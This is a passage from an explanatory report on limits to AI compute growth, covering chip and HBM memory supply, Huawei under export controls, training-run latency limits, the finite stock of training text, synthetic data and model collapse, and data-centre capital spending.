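An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which lithography machines print layers of circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines. China is trying to build its own, but Epoch AI doubts it will succeed before 2030. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced logic wafers, which it cuts into the dies that do the arithmetic.

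SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking dies of DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers and phones. The stacks are then packaged beside the logic die on a thin layer of silicon with thousands of fine connections. TSMC controls nearly all of this step too, with a process called CoWoS.

| Input | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share used by the four largest AI chip designers, 2025 |
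|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 53% | About 12% |
| HBM, by sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 94% | Over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging, wafers a month at year-end | 37,500 | 70,000 | 87% | Over 90% |

The four designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Their shares come from Epoch AI's work on supply constraints. The packaging figures are midpoints of analysts' ranges. Epoch AI calculates wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue by assumed prices, so a price rise would look like extra output. SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 are 4 to 12 percent lower than Epoch AI's, depending on the quarter.

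Even so, supply expanded faster than expected. In 2024 Epoch AI thought leading-edge wafer output would grow 5 to 20 percent a year. It also warned that packaging would be hard to expand, because a new plant needs complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and almost five times as many two years later.

That pace is slowing. Analysts expect capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, an increase of 43 percent. Average capacity over the year would then be about 1.6 times that of 2025. For the computing power of chips sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each packaging wafer would have to carry about 1.6 times as much computing power as in 2025.

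About five months pass between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses the memory. Packaging begins about eight weeks before the designer sells the chip. Server makers then assemble the chips into racks, which can cause further delays. Nvidia, for example, had manufacturing trouble with its 72-chip racks.

### The memory shortage

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Memory replaced it as TSMC expanded packaging capacity. Designers spent about $22 billion on components for AI chips in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of that increase to high-bandwidth memory. Memory's share of the cost rose from 52 to 63 percent, while packaging's fell from 19 to 15 percent. We would expect a scarce input with no good substitute to take a rising share of the cost, but newer chips also carry more memory,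 so higher prices explain only part of the rise.

By 2026 the memory shortage affected even Nvidia, the largest buyer, which uses about half of the world's HBM. Epoch AI reports that the company is downgrading the memory of its flagship chip for 2027 because memory is scarce and expensive.

HBM and ordinary DRAM begin as the same kind of wafer, so a manufacturer can make more HBM by making less memory for phones and computers. Much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from this shift. Micron says a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so the shift reduces the supply of ordinary memory by more than it adds to the supply of HBM. In December 2025 Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, to free supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets.

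AI companies can outbid other buyers because memory is a small part of what they pay for a chip. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, the memory would cost $4,300. Tripling that price would add $8,600, or 22 percent, to the cost of the chip. A company that makes cheap phones is much less able to absorb such an increase.

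So far this is mostly reallocation. Phone makers who put less memory in their phones are substituting in Solow's sense, but AI developers are getting more memory because other users get less. That can continue only until the other users have little memory left to give up. If HBM took 20 percent of all DRAM wafers and its wafer use grew 1.6-fold a year, it would absorb the entire supply in about three and a half years.

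New plants should open before then. At the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to open its next production line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. In China, CXMT is expanding HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. Reallocation can therefore cover the roughly two years it takes to build a factory. If HBM is still scarce in 2029 with these plants running, that would count against Solow's argument.

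Much more of the output of logic wafers could be reallocated to AI. Even if TSMC added no capacity, AI demand growing 1.6-fold a year from 12 percent of output would take four and a half years to use all of it. One customer has dominated an advanced process before, when Apple took around 90 percent of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023. But more logic wafers don't help AI companies while memory is the bottleneck.

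### Custom chips and lower precision

Google's TPUs are the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips. Broadcom, which makes them with Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power of the quarter's shipments doubled, because the average chip was also about a fifth more powerful. Broadcom also has a partnership with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

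Custom chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium compete with Nvidia's for the same advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They can make compute cheaper by letting buyers avoid Nvidia's profit margin, but they don't relieve a shortage of memory. StorageReview reports that Google's TPU 8i, designed for inference, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as its predecessor. This reduces how often the chip has to fetch data from HBM, but it still needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, 750 times its on-chip memory.

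The doubling also refers to peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI cautions that such comparisons are most accurate for training, because inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

Lower numerical precision saves memory. According to Google Cloud, going from 16 to 8 bits per number roughly doubles a chip's throughput and halves the memory bandwidth it needs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, also works with 4 bits, which doubles throughput again. Both figures come from the manufacturer.

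To see what this does for HBM, take a model with a trillion parameters and count only the space for the parameters themselves:

| Bits per parameter | Memory needed | Chips needed, at 288 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 7 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 4 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 2 |

A developer who stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 needs a quarter of the memory, which frees more memory than any new factory will add within a year. But only two more halvings are possible before each parameter is down to a single bit, and accuracy may suffer well before that.

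### China as a test of substitution

Huawei has made the most thorough attempt to do without scarce parts. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, the machines for making them and, since December 2024, HBM. If substitution is as powerful as Solow thought, its effects should be visible in Huawei's case.

Huawei quickly adapted its design, and its new Ascend 950 comes in two versions, one for each stage of answering a user's request. A model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. It then writes the answer token by token, which requires reading the model's parameters from memory again and again. The 950PR, for reading prompts, probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones. The 950DT, for writing answers, uses the scarce HBM and has 2.5 times the bandwidth.

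Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Computing power, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In the last column, a 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as 0.76 of one. The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000.

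By this count, cheaper memory accounts for over two fifths of Huawei's computing power, which is impressive substitution within two years. But foreign HBM accounts for about as much, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's total is also less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will probably produce. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide that year, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

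More memory would not close the gap, because the bottleneck is moving. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei's domestically supplied output into two factors:

lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 that is 73 × 2.7, or roughly 200, and in 2028 it is 11 × 9, or roughly 100. China will have much more memory by then, but Huawei's chips will get less out of each gigabyte than Nvidia's, mainly because China cannot buy the machines to make denser chips. The number of logic wafers is a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 a month from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which would have capacity for 60,000 in 2026.

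Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system joins 384 chips with fast links, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the next one will join 8,192. In the larger system distant chips have to share links, so its performance will depend heavily on software, which is Huawei's weak point. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. There may have been progress since, as the Chinese company Meituan says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

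Horinger is where these substitutes can be seen from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's power supply from the cooling equipment on its roofs and then worked out which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. (Measured against the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI now gives for Colossus 2, it would be 5 percent.)

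Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power capacity at 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.6 kilowatts at Colossus 2. China can use its abundant electricity to make up for inefficient chips, but it still has to make the chips. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Those would equal about 80,000 H100s, no more than Horinger has today.

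Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, and the most effective substitute was to get around the controls by renting those chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei's entire output for that year.

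The United States has moved to close this route. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

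A forecast from a company that would benefit from looser rules deserves some caution, but others also expect a slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects China's lag behind the American frontier to grow from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives a lag of up to nine months.

A lag of three to six months was short for a country that has received only about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72 percent for the United States. Chinese developers evidently got more out of the compute they had. Some of the gain came from better engineering, and some came from training on the outputs of American models, a practice American companies are now trying to prevent.

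China is a harsher test of the substitution argument than an ordinary shortage, because export controls block the tools for making alternatives as well as the chips. When a material becomes expensive, anyone can still buy those tools. Some of the scarcity is Beijing's choice. Tom's Hardware reports that it has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that importing three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

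With those qualifications, the result falls between the two arguments. Huawei's chip output has nearly doubled in a year despite the controls, so there is no sign of collapse. But the substitutes have mostly been worse or temporary, and have left China with a small fraction of the compute it would otherwise have bought. An input can have many substitutes and still be very hard to replace at full scale within a few years.

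### The latency limit on a single training run

A developer with unlimited chips, memory and electricity would eventually be limited by some steps in training that have to happen one after another, which extra chips cannot shorten.

Training data goes through a model in batches. Each batch passes forward through all the layers of the model and then backward, so that the system can work out how to correct the parameters. The next batch needs the corrected parameters, so it has to wait. This gives

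minimum training time = time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Epoch AI estimated the time per layer based on 2024 hardware. A single matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among eight closely linked chips takes another 9.2. Each layer needs eight multiplications in a row, four in each direction, so it takes at least 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds. In a very large cluster, signals also have to travel between groups of chips, which raises the total to about 400 microseconds.

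By a common rule of thumb, a model with 700 trillion parameters should train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 14 quadrillion tokens. With 60 million tokens in a batch, that makes 233 million batches. If the run has to finish within nine months, each batch can take only a tenth of a second. At 120 microseconds per layer, that is enough time for about 850 layers. Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, and a model of this size would have about that many. It is therefore the largest model that can be trained in nine months, and training it takes about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 400 microseconds per layer, the limit falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

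On the same assumptions, the limit depends on three quantities:

largest training run ∝ (training time × batch size / time per layer)^1.5

Either halving the time per layer or doubling the batch size would allow a run 2.8 times as large. Larger batches would be the easiest remedy, but beyond a critical size the extra data barely improves the correction and wastes compute. That critical size may grow as models get larger. If it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, the limit on the size of a run rises by about a factor of ten.

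Other remedies involve the hardware. More direct connections would shorten the path between chips but complicate the wiring. Larger groups of closely linked chips would also help, and Nvidia has already gone from 8 chips per group to 72. Google's newest network connects more than 134,000 TPUs with 40 percent less delay than the previous generation when traffic is light. If all communication in Epoch AI's large cluster took 40 percent less time, the limit would roughly double. Even with instant communication, the multiplications would still take 36 microseconds per layer. Models with fewer layers would need less time in total. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, but it is unclear whether a model could do without them from the start.

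Allowing for these uncertainties, Epoch AI put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. If the largest run of late 2026 takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and growth continues at fivefold a year, developers will reach that range in four to six years. Growth of 3.6-fold a year is more likely once runs stop getting longer, and at that rate developers will reach the range in five to eight years.

The limit could matter sooner for runs that use several sites. In Epoch AI's design for training across 23 data centres, the sites need 220 milliseconds to exchange their corrections after each batch. That is a small delay when a batch takes 4.8 seconds, but it is more than twice the time available per batch in the 700-trillion-parameter example. Unless the exchange can overlap with other work, the chips used for the largest runs will have to be close together, and developers will lose one of their best substitutes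 for power at a single site.

Engineers can calculate this limit years in advance, but no rise in market prices will precede it, because nobody sells shorter delays the way a mine sells copper. The limit would cap the compute used in a single training run, but not the total compute installed.

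## Training data as a finite stock

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written. Of AI's inputs, this text most resembles a mineral reserve, because it took decades to build up, developers used the most accessible part first, and each generation of models has needed more. In PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, who helped estimate how much of this text there is, compared the race for it to a "literal gold rush".

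Unlike gold, though, text is still there after someone has used it, and people keep writing more.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the standard estimate. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. These central values give 440 trillion tokens. Because the margins of error are lopsided, the paper's simulation gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

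Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* then adjusts the 510 trillion tokens of web text for quality and repetition. Experiments with filtering suggested that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on. Models can also benefit from training on the same text several times, which the paper counts as having up to five times as much text. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is about 300 trillion, which is the paper's estimate, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this estimate includes repetition, the amount of distinct, usable text is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

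The largest datasets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on training compute and concluded that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The date is earlier if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

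The original 2022 version projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of them from books, scientific papers and similar collections. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text works at least as well as those collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that training on the same text repeatedly does little harm, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Mineral reserves grow in much the same way when companies learn to mine poorer ores.

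### How little time a larger stock adds

What counts here is the size of the largest single dataset, not total use over the years as in the exponential index for minerals. The earlier formula for demand growing towards a ceiling, ln(ceiling / present level) / ln(g), therefore applies, with the stock of text as the ceiling. Starting from 33 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest recent datasets, it gives:

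| Yearly growth of datasets | Years to reach 300 trillion tokens | Years to reach 1,500 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 2× | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1.5× | 5.4 | 9.4 |

At the historical growth rate, a fivefold larger stock delays exhaustion by 22 months. The 2024 revision, for example, raised the estimate of the stock about 30-fold, which should add 3.9 years, and the expected exhaustion date moved from 2024 to 2028.

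New writing adds even less. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, and even 10 percent growth would delay full use of the stock by only four months. Common Crawl, the open web archive behind most training sets, holds over 300 billion pages and collects 3 to 5 billion more each month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). That would be growth of 12 to 20 percent a year if every page were new, but some are fresh copies of old ones.

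Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Commissioned writing is a backstop in Solow's sense, but it is so expensive that almost any other source of data is attractive by comparison.

### How much text developers use now

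Elon Musk has claimed that AI has exhausted all human data for training, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports both remarks and disputes them. The largest AI companies do not publish the size of their datasets, so the evidence comes from developers that are more open.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists another model with 36 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using 12.5 trillion. Among open models, datasets have grown about 1.5-fold a year. If datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would now have about 86 trillion.

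Some of that growth came from text written by AI models. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 19.7 trillion tokens, of which 4.5 trillion are synthetic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, used a dataset of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic. Without the synthetic text, the two datasets contain about 15 trillion and 12 trillion tokens, no more than Meta's Llama 3 was trained on in 2024.

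This looks like a gradual slowdown well below the estimated limit. But it is weak evidence of scarcity, because these developers also have much less compute than the leading companies. Collecting more text still yields new data, at least for code. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 28 percent more distinct code tokens after its developers refreshed and widened their collection.

Compute gives a rough estimate of how much data the largest companies need. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best dataset size for a training run of C FLOP is √(20C/6) tokens. If the largest run of late 2026 takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and uses all of it to train on text, it would need about 130 trillion tokens. A run ten times as large would need about 410 trillion, roughly the whole stock. If compute grows 3.6 to 5 times a year, the range discussed earlier, developers would reach that size in 2028, so the original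 forecast still looks reasonable for these companies.

### Reading the same text again

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues measured how well repeating training data makes up for missing text. They found that repeated passes could compensate for losing up to 75 percent of a dataset, and estimated that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. In their formula, each further pass helps less than the one before but never does harm.

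Later experiments contradict that last part. A model that reads the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, discuss a formula that includes this effect:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(UR)ᵝ + P(R − 1)ᵟ(N/Uᵞ)ᵏ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes. Researchers fit the constants to experiments. More passes shrink the third term but increase the fourth, which is the penalty for memorising. This penalty also rises with the size of the model, so adding compute eventually increases the loss. For a dataset of 100 million tokens, earlier recipes stopped improving at about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

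There are ways to delay this. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave better results than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

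Kim and colleagues estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best recipe. The estimate is for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models, so even unlimited compute would replace only about four fifths of the text. They expect the saving to persist with more text, but frontier datasets are more than 100,000 times larger than theirs. Baron and colleagues used better settings and the same averaging method to make loss fall steadily as compute increased. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their perplexity, a measure derived from loss, was 14 percent lower than the best an earlier recipe achieved.

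Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found an improvement that needs less compute. Training on smaller batches of text adds some randomness to each correction of the model, which seems to discourage memorising. Together with a few other changes, this raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. However, smaller batches require more steps, which have to happen one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens could take more than 20 years to get close to the best result.

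Extra chips can shorten each step somewhat, but not nearly enough to fit 20 years into nine months. Developers would have to use larger batches and accept a smaller gain. At frontier scale, the latency limit on a single training run therefore constrains the substitute for text.

### Text written by models

Models already generate text on a scale comparable to the stock of human-written text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. For training data, most developers use models more deliberately, to rewrite existing documents.

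Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. A small model trained on a mix of the originals and the rephrased versions predicted ordinary web text as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much original text. The gain levelled off at 32 versions, by which point the rephrased text was about 18 times as long as the original. When they instead lengthened each document by inserting explanations of how one passage leads to the next, the figure rose to 1.80.

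Even these gains may come partly from the rephrasing model's own training data. The model was a version of Llama 3.1, which had learned from trillions of tokens, so it could add knowledge that was not in the original documents. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think this does not explain the whole gain, but they did not train a rephrasing model from scratch on the same text.

Rewriting takes much less compute than training. If a model with 8 billion parameters generated K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it would need 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 4 percent of the compute needed to train the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon on 22 trillion tokens.

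### When models learn from their own output

Synthetic text could also degrade the stock of training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024) describes model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output and drifts further from the original data.

For example, suppose a model learns the average and spread of people's heights from 100 measurements, then invents 100 new heights for the next model to learn from, and so on. A sample of 100 tends to miss rare values, so the variance (a measure of spread) shrinks by an average of 1 percent each round. After 100 rounds it averages 37 percent of its true value, and very tall and very short people have almost disappeared from the data.

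This happens only if each round discards the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, error grows without limit if new data replace the old, but keeping all the data almost surely prevents collapse. In the heights example, a bound in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) implies that if each round keeps all earlier data, the expected variance never falls below 98 percent of the true value.

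Developers do keep their old data, but they may be unable to tell which new web pages a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer studied this situation for normally distributed data. Estimates converge on the truth exactly when

Σ (1 − αₜ)wₜ = ∞

where αₜ is the generated share of the batch added in round t, and wₜ is that batch's share of all data so far. With equal batches, wₜ is about 1/t. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so any constant share of human data is enough, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly, for example as 1/log t, but not as 1/√t.

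Even when a model eventually avoids collapse, it learns more slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic. For batches that are 90 percent synthetic, the equations imply that halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with about twice as many for human data alone. The mathematics covers only simple distributions, but an experiment with a small image generator gave results consistent with it.

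Companies that train on each other's output may be more vulnerable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes how models that learn only from one another can pass their errors to another model and degrade it, even if much of that model's own data is natural.

Model collapse is therefore avoidable, and current practice is far from the worst case. Synthetic text reached 64 percent of Solar Open's data in the later phases of training, but developers select and filter such text and keep the human text as well. Some developers still prefer to avoid synthetic text. GLM-5's developers, for example, filtered it out of part of their data.

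### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues counted an image or a second of video as roughly 30 tokens. On that basis, the web holds about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. They did not think this would be enough to prevent a bottleneck. In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the data available, which would add 15 months if the amount used in training grows 2.4-fold a year.

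The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts video at up to 10 quadrillion tokens and says sensors in connected devices could produce 100 quadrillion a year. These totals are a poor guide to how much a language model would learn, because a temperature sensor that reports the same value every minute produces many tokens but almost no information.

Private text is more useful but harder to get. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and using all of it would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could use it all, because that would violate users' privacy and the text belongs to competing companies.

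### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program called a verifier checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model doesn't need an example solution to copy. A maths problem needs only its final answer, and a programming task needs only a set of tests.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes training a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then training one model to imitate them all. *K2-Horizon* used five experts, including one for search and one for office work, and trained them in practice environments such as a search engine and simulated users.

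The method can use a lot of compute to gain a little information. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, at 10,000 tokens per try, generates about 10 million tokens for a solution that a person might have written in a page. But if nobody has written the solution down, the method may be the only way to get it.

A model that never succeeds learns nothing from a pass-or-fail check, so it has to be fairly capable before reinforcement learning begins. Both developers therefore started with models already trained on at least 15 trillion tokens, and for K2-Horizon, training on text still took most of the compute. So far, reinforcement learning has added to what models learn from human text without replacing it.

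### Compute in place of text

At the historical growth rate of datasets, none of these substitutes would last long:

| Substitute | Equivalent increase in text | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes, larger models and averaging | Up to 5.17× | 23 months |
| Rewritten documents | 1.48× to 1.80× | 5 to 8 months |
| Images, video and audio | About 3× | 15 months |
| Private text | Not a single factor | About 18 months |

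Even if the gains added up in full, they would postpone the limit by little more than five years. The real total is smaller because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some repetition. *The Limits to Growth* uses the same arithmetic, which applies here as long as datasets have to keep growing 2.4-fold a year.

Solow would reply that companies can substitute compute for text, using more of it for repeating, averaging, rewriting and reinforcement learning. A shortage of text would then increase the demand for compute. But if these substitutes work poorly, companies would gain less from each extra chip and have less reason to buy it. Epoch AI estimates that with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models alone could still bring gains equivalent to up to a 100-fold increase in compute before levelling off.

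Substitution also began before the text ran out. Solow expected rising prices to prompt substitution, but most web text is free, so no price increase could have signalled scarcity. Instead, the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues helped prompt it, and the studies by Kim, Baron and Min all cite that forecast as a reason to look for alternatives.

The weak point of the substitution argument is that compute can replace only so much text. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, it replaced at most four fifths, which resembles an elasticity of substitution below one. Min's extra passes suggest that better methods can raise this limit, but researchers have to discover each one.

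For some tasks, nobody has yet shown a good substitute. The International AI Safety Report names creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses, where no program can reliably check an answer and errors in synthetic data could build up. Researchers are trying to train models to judge such work. Unrecorded facts are a harder case, because a person or machine has to observe them, and rereading or rephrasing existing text cannot supply them.

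## Capital spending and construction time

Most of the substitutes for a scarce input cost money. Turbines replace a grid connection, extra compute replaces text, and scarce memory goes to the highest bidder. Solow's argument assumes that an economy can keep adding capital, meaning machines and buildings, and finance is the money that pays for them. A shortage of either could slow the growth of compute. Developers who lack finance have sites and willing suppliers but cannot pay, while a shortage of equipment or builders leaves companies with money they cannot spend on time.

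### Spending overtakes cash flow

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* combines past spending by the largest data-centre owners with analysts' average forecasts:

| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1,100 | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 1,200 | +9% |
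| 2029 (forecast) | 1,100 | −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | 1,200 | +9% |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the companies' capital spending plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total is up to $828 billion. It includes some spending on warehouses, offices and rockets, because companies do not consistently report their AI spending separately.

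In June 2026 Epoch AI compared this spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. For Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together, cash flow had grown 23 percent a year since 2023 and capital spending 70 percent. The two trend lines crossed in the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter.

As forecast, the five companies' combined spending exceeded their cash flow. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that they spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion. This had never happened before in data going back to 2011. Alphabet and Meta began spending more than they took in sooner than their own trends implied, though Alphabet's third quarter also included a European fine and a build-up of chip stocks. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over that quarter.

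The companies first cut share buybacks by 83 percent, which freed $68 billion, but they can't repeat that saving. They have also turned to outside investors. Alphabet raised about $41 billion from new shares and debt, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017.

All five companies are still profitable, and Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities. But Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. China National Radio reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies to spend more than they take in during 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

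### When the trend has to bend

Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. The estimate counts computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending, so it is too low if businesses are buying fewer ordinary computers.

If this investment grows 70 percent a year and the economy 5 percent in current dollars, the share grows 1.62-fold a year. The time until it reaches 5 percent of output is

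ln(5 / 1.4) / ln(1.62) = 2.6 years

That is autumn 2028. By the end of 2030 the share would be 14 percent, about the same as all American business investment today. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) gives a higher starting point, with the capital spending of five large companies, at home and abroad, equal to about 2 percent of American output in the same quarter. Starting from that figure brings both dates forward by about nine months.

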